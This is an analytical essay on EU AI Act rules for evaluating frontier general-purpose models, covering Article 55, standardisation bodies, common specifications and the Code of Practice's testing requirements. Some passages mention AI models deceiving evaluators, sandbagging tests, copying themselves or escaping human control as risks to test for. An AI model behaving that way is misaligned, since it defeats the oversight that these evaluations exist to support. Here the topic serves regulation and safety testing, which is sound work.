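# Who may set the EU's standards for evaluating frontier AI models

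## What does the AI Act require, and which bodies are involved?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024 as a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, the finished applications that people use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which are large models that can perform many kinds of task and that other companies build into their own products. Providers of the most capable GPAI models must test them for risks to society as a whole.

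The Act does not specify how good that testing has to be. Its drafters expected the detail to come from harmonised standards, which private standardisation bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. So far it has come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission's AI Office facilitated, and from the Office's own guidance. Whether EU law permits this arrangement, and whether it is a good one, depends first on what the Act requires and what each body does under it.

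### Which models carry the duty

Article 3 of the amended AI Act calls a model general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently and can go into many downstream products, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This definition is imprecise, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a numerical threshold. They generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A floating-point operation is a single step of computer arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

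Providers must evaluate only some GPAI models for systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely along the chain of companies that build on the model. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as those models improve.

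Because capabilities are hard to compare and training computation is easy to count, Article 51 bases a legal presumption on computation. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models. The provider of a model above this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

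The 10^25 threshold has become dated. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. In April 2026, he wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Commission has advice on compute thresholds in one of the six reports by outside experts collected by its in-house Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025), and it can change the figure itself by delegated act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes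 an internal note, seen by MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the threshold.

The number matters for evaluation standards because it determines how many companies must meet them. A protocol that suits three or four large laboratories may be too demanding for the smaller providers on a list of thirty.

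### What Article 55 asks for

Article 55(1) sets out the extra duties of providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. Under point (a), they must evaluate the model in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks stem from the model's development, market release or use. Points (c) and (d) concern serious incidents and cybersecurity.

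The key phrase in point (a) sets two requirements that can conflict. "Standardised" suggests a procedure that many testers follow in the same way, so that others can compare their results, while "state of the art" suggests whatever the best testers do now, which in this field can change within months. By the time a protocol has become standard, it may no longer be the best available. The Act has no rule for that case, and it does not name a protocol or a body to approve one.

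"Standardised" does not mean the same as "harmonised standard", a term the Act defines separately. Under Article 55(2), a provider can show that it complies by following a harmonised standard. It may also rely on a code of practice until such a standard exists, or show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", though the Act does not define "adequate".

The timing of evaluations is also unclear, because it is not obvious how the Act's preamble fits with Article 2(8). In the preamble, *Recital 114* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) calls for the necessary evaluations, particularly before a model first reaches the market, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before market release from the Act's scope.

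To find out, for example, whether its new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, a provider has to make at least four choices that Article 55 does not specify.

Whoever drafts a standard must first decide whether biology belongs on the list of risks. The Act's preamble gives only partial guidance. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives an explicitly non-exhaustive list that includes major accidents, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, loss of control over models, models that copy themselves, disinformation and harmful bias. Scientists can investigate whether a model has a given capability and whether a reliable test for it exists, but they cannot determine whether a threat to elections deserves as much testing effort as the threat of an epidemic. The definition of systemic risk adds a further difficulty, because it covers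 only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and far weaker models also produce biased output. A drafter who starts from the definition might therefore drop harmful bias from the list, while one who starts from the recital would keep it, and no experiment can settle which of them is right.

Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into bringing out what the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. The same model may fail when a tester asks once in plain words, and succeed when someone gives it tools, rewrites the prompt or trains away its refusals. Repetition alone can make a large difference. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. How the success rate rises with effort is a technical question that researchers can answer by measurement, but choosing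 whether the test should imitate a bored teenager or a well-funded group with months to spare is a judgement about which threats to protect against and how much cost to impose on providers.

The Act also leaves open who may do the testing. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, and Article 55 does not mention outside testers. When the Commission appoints experts to run its own evaluation under Article 92, they must be independent of any AI provider, but no such rule applies to a provider's own evaluation team. Choosing testers is partly a technical matter, because they need certain skills, security and access, which may mean sending the model questions or inspecting its internal parameters. But how far the public should trust a company's evaluation of its own product, and how much commercial secrecy the company should give up for a second opinion,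 are not technical questions.

Finally, someone has to decide what result is good enough. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but sets no acceptable level. Statistics can narrow down the probability. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many people will use the model, how bad the outcome would be and what society loses if the model stays off the market. Experts can estimate all of these, but they have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept.

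Real evaluation protocols mix these questions together. An instruction to run a hundred attempts with web access looks like laboratory procedure, but it also determines what kind of attacker the public is protected from, so a body with excellent engineers and no mandate to weigh public risks will end up weighing them anyway.

### The bodies

The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. Article 88 gives it exclusive power to supervise providers of GPAI models and enforce their duties under Chapter V. National authorities can only ask it to use these powers.

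The AI Office does this work from day to day. It is part of the Commission, not an independent agency with its own legal personality and management board. Article 3(47) describes it as a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act is legally a reference to the Commission. The Act requires the Commission to report by August 2029 on whether the EU might need an agency. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Office now also has exclusive oversight of most AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model.

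Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, and the representatives choose a chair from among themselves. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the Board's secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board mainly advises. Until July 2026, it also assessed, together with the Office, whether a code of practice was adequate. The Commission now makes that assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

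The Commission selects the members of the scientific panel, who must be experts independent of AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that seems dangerous. It also helps develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating models, but it cannot prescribe them.

The Commission appoints the advisory forum's members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. It must consult the forum before requesting standards or adopting its own technical rules in their place. CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats.

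CEN and CENELEC are private European associations of national standardisation bodies. Their joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, drafts European AI standards. The associations have no power to enforce the Act, and their standards gain legal effect under it only when the Commission publishes a reference to them.

Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, passed the Act and can amend it, as they did with the Digital Omnibus. Either can block a delegated act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Neither can veto implementing acts, which go before a committee of member state representatives.

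### Instruments and dates

Between them these bodies have seven instruments that could affect how providers evaluate their models:

- Harmonised standards: CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows a published one enjoys a presumption of conformity.
- Common specifications: the Commission adopts these technical rules by implementing act when standards are missing or inadequate, and they carry the same presumption.
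- Codes of practice: providers may rely on these voluntary texts to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but gain no presumption.
- Common rules: the Commission may impose these by implementing act if no code was ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.
- Guidelines: the Commission publishes its reading of the Act, which, in the words of SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a university copy of a Commission page, is "not legally binding" but will guide enforcement.
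- Delegated acts: the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and several annexes this way, but Article 97 lists no such power over Article 55.
- Individual decisions: the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, request measures and impose fines.

The Commission could once approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

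The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties in Chapter V, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice was due on 2 May 2025 but was published on 10 July, about three weeks before providers had to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply.

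The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards for those systems were late. Providers of GPAI models got no such postponement. They have had a duty to use standardised protocols since August 2025, although no harmonised standard defines those protocols.

### Four tests of legitimacy

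Whether a body may set these standards is partly a legal question. A body passes the test of legality if the EU Treaties or the Act give it the power it uses and it stays within that power. A lawful arrangement can still be a bad one, and political scientists who study the EU have developed three further tests for judging whether it is.

The concepts of input and output legitimacy come from Fritz Scharpf, who set them out in *Governing in Europe* (1999). A rule has input legitimacy (government by the people) if those who live under it had a say in it, usually through representatives, and output legitimacy (government for the people) if it solves a problem they share. Scharpf thought the EU had to rely mainly on output legitimacy because it lacks the strong common identity that majority rule depends on. He counted independent expertise among the ways to secure output legitimacy. Vivien Schmidt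 added throughput legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It depends on whether the procedure between input and output is effective, accountable, transparent and open to the people it affects.

For model evaluations, the input test is about who was represented when the drafters chose which risks to cover and what kind of attacker to assume. The throughput test is whether outsiders could read and comment on the drafts and learn why the drafters rejected a proposal. The output test is whether the evaluations catch dangerous capabilities in time, at a tolerable cost, and keep doing so as models change.

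Schmidt also argued that good results and strong representation can each make up for weakness in the other. A fair procedure cannot make up for weakness in either, but a bad one can discredit both. For example, a few experts meeting in private might write a protocol in six months that catches more dangerous models than one developed over five years of open meetings. But they could quickly lose credit for their work if the public learned that employees of the companies being tested had written the protocol.

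## How is delegation to standardisation bodies meant to work?

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products under the New Approach, in which a law sets only the "essential requirements" a product must meet and private European standardisation bodies write the technical detail. For example, EU law requires that toys for small children have no parts they could choke on. The European toy standard, EN 71, turns this into a test by requiring that no removable part fit entirely inside a cylinder of a fixed size. Any laboratory can repeat the test and should get the same result.

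This way, legislators don't have to debate details such as the size of cylinders, and the standardisation bodies can revise a test without a new law. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but then has to show by other means that the toy is safe. The AI Act uses the same method for high-risk AI systems, and Article 40 extends it to GPAI models. So far, the Commission has started the process only for high-risk systems.

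### From request to presumption

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 lays down the procedure. The Commission first sends a standardisation request, with a deadline, to one or more of three recognised bodies: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications. The request lists the standards the Commission wants and the legal provisions they should cover. For AI standards, the Commission must also consult the AI Board and stakeholders while preparing the request.

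Standardisation bodies may refuse a request from the European Commission. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks for standards on high-risk AI systems, says that an earlier request from 2023 would stay in force if the bodies refused the new one. CEN and CENELEC had accepted the earlier request, and JTC 21, the joint committee they set up in 2021, drafts the standards.

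Experts join JTC 21 through their national standardisation bodies and try to reach consensus on a text. European Commission officials follow the work closely but do not write any of it. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who was inquiring into the openness of the process, that seven of its officials attended JTC 21 as observers, including five from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. The officials explain the Act to the experts and point out problems that would later prevent approval. The Commission said it had no power to interfere with a standard's technical content, provided that the drafters follow EU procedure and the text meets the legal requirements.

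A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where any stakeholder can comment, and the national standardisation bodies then normally vote on the final text. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the standardisation body publishes the standard after the vote, and the standard is then cited in the EU's Official Journal.

Before citing a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and the original request. It often hires outside consultants for this, but it has kept the review of AI standards in-house, with staff from the AI Office and support from the Joint Research Centre. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried out the review on all the existing drafts. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together.

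Citation creates the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's Q&A on AI standards, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so each cited standard includes an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements.

A member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection if it thinks a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Companies and campaign groups can comment during the public enquiry, but they cannot lodge a formal objection.

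The Commission therefore controls the start and end of the process, while the standardisation bodies control most of what happens in between. The Commission can refuse to give a text legal effect, but to get a different text it has to persuade the experts to write one.

### The missing request for general-purpose models

This procedure cannot begin for GPAI models until the Commission sends a request. Under the amended wording of Article 40(2), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission "shall issue, without undue delay," requests covering all the requirements for high-risk systems "and, as applicable," requests covering the obligations of GPAI providers.

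The words "as applicable" in Article 40(2) are ambiguous. They could let the Commission decide whether and when GPAI standards would be useful. But Article 40(1) uses the same words only to match each kind of product with its own rules, so that standards for systems support the high-risk requirements and standards for models support Chapter V. If the words mean the same thing in Article 40(2), the Commission must request GPAI standards, and it had not done so by December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force. This second reading seems more natural to me, though the drafting is loose enough for the Commission to defend its delay.

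Neither of the Commission's two requests covers GPAI models. The one from May 2023 and its replacement from June 2025 list the same ten areas: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The 2025 request ties them to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, all of which concern high-risk systems. (The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives the range as Articles 10 to 15, but the request itself includes Article 9, on risk management.)

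The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* confirms that the request excludes the obligations for GPAI models, but adds that the standards should still work for high-risk systems that contain a GPAI model. A hospital's diagnostic software might therefore have to meet an accuracy standard even if it runs on a large language model. Testing against that standard would show how accurately the software diagnoses patients, but not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

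As of early December 2026, the Commission seems not to have requested standards for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In May 2026, its questions and answers still described the current standards work as covering only high-risk systems. In July, the Digital Omnibus added a duty to request further standards, but these are for companies whose high-risk AI must also comply with EU product laws, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

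The Commission is waiting because it wants to try out the Code of Practice first. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that work on standards would begin only after feedback from the Code's use, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. He also warned that new technology and rule changes could make the eventual standards less relevant.

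There is a good case for some delay. Drafters would know more about which evaluation methods work after watching providers use them, and a premature standard would give weak methods a presumption of conformity. But the Commission did not wait for such experience before requesting standards for high-risk systems. It sent the first request more than a year before the Act became law and replaced it once the final text was known. It could likewise have let JTC 21 start on standards for GPAI models while the Code was in use, at the risk of having to revise the request later.

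### How long the first standard took

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The Joint Research Centre attributed the slow start to disagreement over which new standards to begin and what each should cover, and said the disagreement had tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees.

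JTC 21 missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, which the replacement request had set only ten weeks earlier, on 23 June. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted in mid-October, which they called exceptional. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the wider working groups gave final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the bodies would skip the formal vote. They would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so a mistake found during the enquiry might not be corrected until then. The new target was the fourth quarter of 2026.

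The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert gives 12 July as the date of adoption and records that the Commission's decision citing the standard took effect on 14 October.

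The first presumption of conformity thus came almost 41 months after the first request, and it covered one of ten areas. That area, quality management, was relatively familiar to standardisation bodies, which have published on it for decades. They have far less experience with testing whether a model can deceive its developers or help with a cyberattack.

If the Commission sent a GPAI request in January 2027 and the work took equally long, the first presumption of conformity would take effect in mid-2030, close to the date in Bertuzzi's report. JTC 21 might be faster if it could build on the Code. Even so, EN 18286 was cited about a year after October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC were about to open its public enquiry. A complete draft on model evaluation might also take about a year to gain legal effect, and the models it was written for could be out of date by then.

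The current request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission could add GPAI models in a replacement request, but it has not announced that it will.

### Common specifications

If standards are not delivered or are inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to instead adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

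The Commission can use this power only if it has first requested a harmonised standard and one of four things has happened: no standardisation body accepted the request, the bodies missed the deadline, the standards did not sufficiently address fundamental rights, or the standards did not comply with the request. In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and no such reference may be expected within a reasonable period.

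For high-risk systems, the missed deadline of August 2025 met one of these conditions. The Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It valued the standardisation process because its results reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and it wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. In the meantime, it could publish guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

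Article 41 also covers the obligations of GPAI model providers, but the Commission cannot yet use the power for them because it has apparently never requested a standard. Before issuing its own evaluation protocol with a presumption of conformity, it would have to request one from CEN and CENELEC, and they would have to refuse, deliver it late or deliver something inadequate. By delaying the request, the Commission has also delayed when it could write the rules itself.

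The Digital Omnibus did not remove this obstacle. The text that the Council circulated in June 2026 amends Articles 40 and 42 but not Article 41, and the European Parliament (2026) notes that this text corresponds to the final regulation.

### Could an evaluation standard pass the Commission's review?

The Commission would have to approve any standard JTC 21 wrote for frontier evaluations, and it has already rejected an established standard for another part of the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and adopting ISO/IEC 42001 could have saved JTC 21 a great deal of work. But the Commission found "foundational differences" between the Act and the standard in their concept of risk and the purpose of their management systems.

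According to the Joint Research Centre, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, if a company's recruitment software wrongly rejects qualified women, insurance against lawsuits would reduce the company's risk but do nothing for the applicants. The Commission therefore had JTC 21 write a new standard, which became EN 18286.

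A standard on frontier evaluations could have the same problem if its drafters borrowed from AI companies' internal policies. A company may reasonably care most about harms that would damage its business, while Article 55 is about harm to the public. The 2025 request lets drafters use ISO and IEC standards only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations, and a GPAI request would probably contain a similar condition.

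For its final review of the high-risk standards, the Commission plans to use a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, tests should be reproducible and allow compliance to be verified objectively. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and avoid interpreting the law. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it.

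EN 71's cylinder meets these criteria easily, and some model evaluations could too. If a standard fixed the questions, the settings and the number of attempts, two laboratories giving the same model a multiple-choice test in virology should get similar scores. But every laboratory would need a copy of the questions, and if the questions leaked into the training data of later models, high scores would no longer be good evidence of what those models know.

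Open-ended testing is harder to standardise. Two teams of biologists could each spend three weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of the same model, and only one might succeed, perhaps because it had more experience, more computing power or a single clever idea. A standard could reduce this variation by prescribing every step, but real attackers would not follow those steps.

The criterion about competence and resources is the hardest to reconcile with frontier evaluation. A team that lacks skill or resources can test a dangerous model and honestly report that it found nothing. To prevent this, a standard would have to specify the skills testers need and how much time, computing power and model access they must have. But these are requirements on the provider and its staff, which drafters should avoid under the checklist.

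If a standard set a pass mark, such as a maximum success rate of 1% on a dangerous task, its drafters would arguably be interpreting what the Act means by adequate mitigation. If it set none, two providers could follow it, get the same result and draw opposite conclusions about whether to release their models.

The 2025 request defines the state of the art by reference to "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and to accepted good practice. That definition suits mature technologies, but a frontier evaluation standard built on consolidated findings could leave out the newest techniques, which may be the most likely to reveal a new danger.

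A standard is still possible despite these difficulties, because the Commission does not seem to apply the checklist literally. It cited EN 18286 even though that standard is largely about how a provider runs its organisation, presumably because Article 17 regulates the same thing. Article 55 also regulates what providers do, so drafters could argue for the same treatment. The 2025 request also allows specifications based on processes or methods, and the Joint Research Centre says that standards need not prescribe a metric and threshold for every system if they give clear criteria for choosing them.

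The most realistic option may therefore be a standard for the evaluation process. It could require providers to describe the attackers they have in mind, justify the effort they put into elicitation, report every attempt and keep records detailed enough for the AI Office to repeat parts of the work. Such a standard would go out of date more slowly than a list of tests. But a provider could follow every step and still evaluate its model badly, and because of the presumption of conformity, the AI Office would then have to prove that the evaluation was inadequate. Requiring minimum levels of skill and effort would make bad evaluations less likely, but the drafters would have to persuade the Commission to accept those minimums despite its checklist.

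## What does the Code of Practice count as an adequate evaluation?

No harmonised standard is expected soon, so providers rely on the Code of Practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed. Its Safety and Security chapter is the nearest thing the EU has to a standard for evaluating frontier models. The chapter is much more detailed than the Act about how providers should test, but it mostly lets them decide what result is good enough.

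### The procedure in Article 56

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draft them, while civil society, academia and other companies "may support the process". The article does not specify who writes the text. The Office and the AI Board must aim for a code that covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including procedures for assessing systemic risks, and that takes account of everyone's interests, including those of the people affected.

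The next step is to assess whether the code is adequate. The Office and the Board did this jointly until the Digital Omnibus left it to the Commission. A positive finding covers the code as a whole, so it does not establish that any particular evaluation a company carries out under the code is good enough.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity by implementing act. The Commission's fallback power to impose common rules is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. But because the drafters finished the Code before the August 2025 deadline, the Commission can now impose common rules only if it finds the Code inadequate, which would mean reversing its own assessment.

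After the amendment, Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving one. Recital 41 of the amending regulation suggests that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" instead. The recital cites Article 54(2), which covers companies' authorised representatives, but this is presumably an error for Article 55(2).

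### How the Code came about

The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups. It chose them for their expertise, their independence (including a lack of financial interests), and a balance of gender and geography, according to the chairs' account in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nine of the 13 worked on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the risk assessment group, Yoshua Bengio the technical mitigation group, and Marietje Schaake the governance group.

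An initial consultation, which closed in September 2024, drew 427 submissions. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and the chairs received 354 responses to it. The second draft, which the European Commission dates to 19 December, drew 336. The third draft was due in mid-February 2025 but came out on 11 March, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and participants had until 30 March to comment. The chairs also held workshops for providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) puts the total number of participants at nearly 1,000.

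The text became shorter during drafting, going from 16 commitments on systemic risk in the third draft to ten in the final chapter. By then the chairs had also dropped key performance indicators, the measurable targets that Article 56 mentions as an option, and put more weight on reporting instead.

The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, and on 1 August the Commission endorsed it in an opinion, C(2025) 5361. The AI Board also found it adequate. Under the EU Treaties, an opinion is not binding. The Commission did not adopt an implementing act, so the Code did not gain general validity.

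The endorsement gave signatories no presumption of conformity, and the preamble to the third draft had already stated that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

### Who signed

The journalist Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including those five, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and a number of much smaller firms. The Safety and Security chapter may never apply to many of the smaller firms, because it covers only providers of models with systemic risk.

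xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, but for evaluations it is in the same position as OpenAI or Google.

Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*) and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. In August 2026, it accepted a different European code, which deals with telling the public when content comes from AI and does not cover evaluating models for systemic risk (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Code of Practice's list of signatories either.

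Providers that have not signed the Code have the same duties as signatories but must find their own way to show compliance. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Signatories also have regular contact with the regulator through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (2026).

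### Which risks, and when

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the chapter's full text and a statement by the nine experts who led the drafting. The experts say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they warn that the Act's computation threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

Signatories must assess four risks for every model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could help people carry out attacks or cause accidents.
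- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could be used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes threats to privacy, the environment and democratic processes. For these, each provider judges whether its model poses a systemic risk. Harmful bias is in this group, so a provider must consider it but can conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

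The chapter also makes it clearer than the Act does when a signatory must evaluate a model. A signatory must carry out a full assessment before it places a model on the market. During development, it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses, for instance whenever training has used a certain amount of computation. These lighter evaluations do not have to meet the quality requirements described below.

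### Rigour

For a full assessment, signatories must carry out evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The chapter lists suitable methods but doesn't require any one of them. They include question sets, red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Every assessment must include some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

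The chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond "best practice", which it defines as what the providers of these models accept as best. This is almost the opposite of the definition in the Commission's standardisation request, which relies on consolidated findings. A technique that a university published last month could count as state of the art under the Code long before a standards committee would consider it settled. The drawback is that no one has listed such techniques. The provider chooses which to use, records its reasons and explains them if the AI Office asks.

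The drafters thus largely favoured the state of the art over the "standardised" protocols that Article 55 also requires. The chapter names no benchmark or protocol that all signatories must use, so two providers could both comply and still produce results that nobody can compare.

The chapter sets three criteria of scientific quality instead of common tests. An evaluation has internal validity if its results are accurate in the test setting. It has external validity if the results are a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and it is reproducible if others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A multiple-choice virology test might be internally valid and reproducible but reveal little about whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

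These criteria are sensible, but they have no minimum values. For example, the chapter mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of internal validity but gives no number. A provider could defend either 30 attempts or 300, depending on how it describes the risk, although a model that fails 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%.

### Elicitation

The requirements on elicitation are stricter. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques and minimise the risk that the model deceives them, including by deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging).

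The chapter adds two minimum conditions. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the malicious actors in the relevant risk scenario, and they must test the model as people will probably use it. If a provider expects customers to connect its model to a web browser and a code editor, testing it in a chat window without those tools is not enough.

However, the condition about malicious actors depends on the scenario, which the provider writes. The chapter requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail, so the provider still decides whether its testers imitate an amateur or a well-funded group.

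The Code is more precise about cybersecurity. It requires providers to protect their models against outside attackers comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. If it had a similar description of the people who might misuse a model for biological weapons, every signatory would know how hard its testers must try. I think this omission is the most important gap in the Code's evaluation requirements.

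### People, time and access

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. The chapter's examples of sufficient expertise are a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, the design of a recognised evaluation method, and three years of work in the field. A team testing for biological risk would need both machine-learning engineers and people who understand biology.

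Teams must also have enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum "for most systemic risks". A provider that allowed its testers only three days would need to explain why. The chapter requires only that computing power and staff be adequate.

The Code also says that evaluation teams should, where appropriate, be able to inspect the model's internal workings, read its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering) and test a version with as few safeguards as possible. Without such a version, testers may mistake a refusal for an inability and miss a capability that an attacker could uncover by removing the safeguards.

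The Code comes much closer to what frontier evaluation needs than a harmonised standard might. The Commission's checklist for standards discourages requirements on competence and resources, whereas the Code has many. But the most important ones still depend on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) criticise the Code for not specifying what appropriate access means in practice. They also observe that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their findings less reliable.

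### External evaluators

Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have independent external evaluators test it for each systemic risk before release. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. They must not depend on the provider financially or in any other way, and they are entitled to the same kind of access, time and resources as internal teams. The provider selects the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office. The chapter does not specify how many evaluators a provider needs.

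A provider can do without external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

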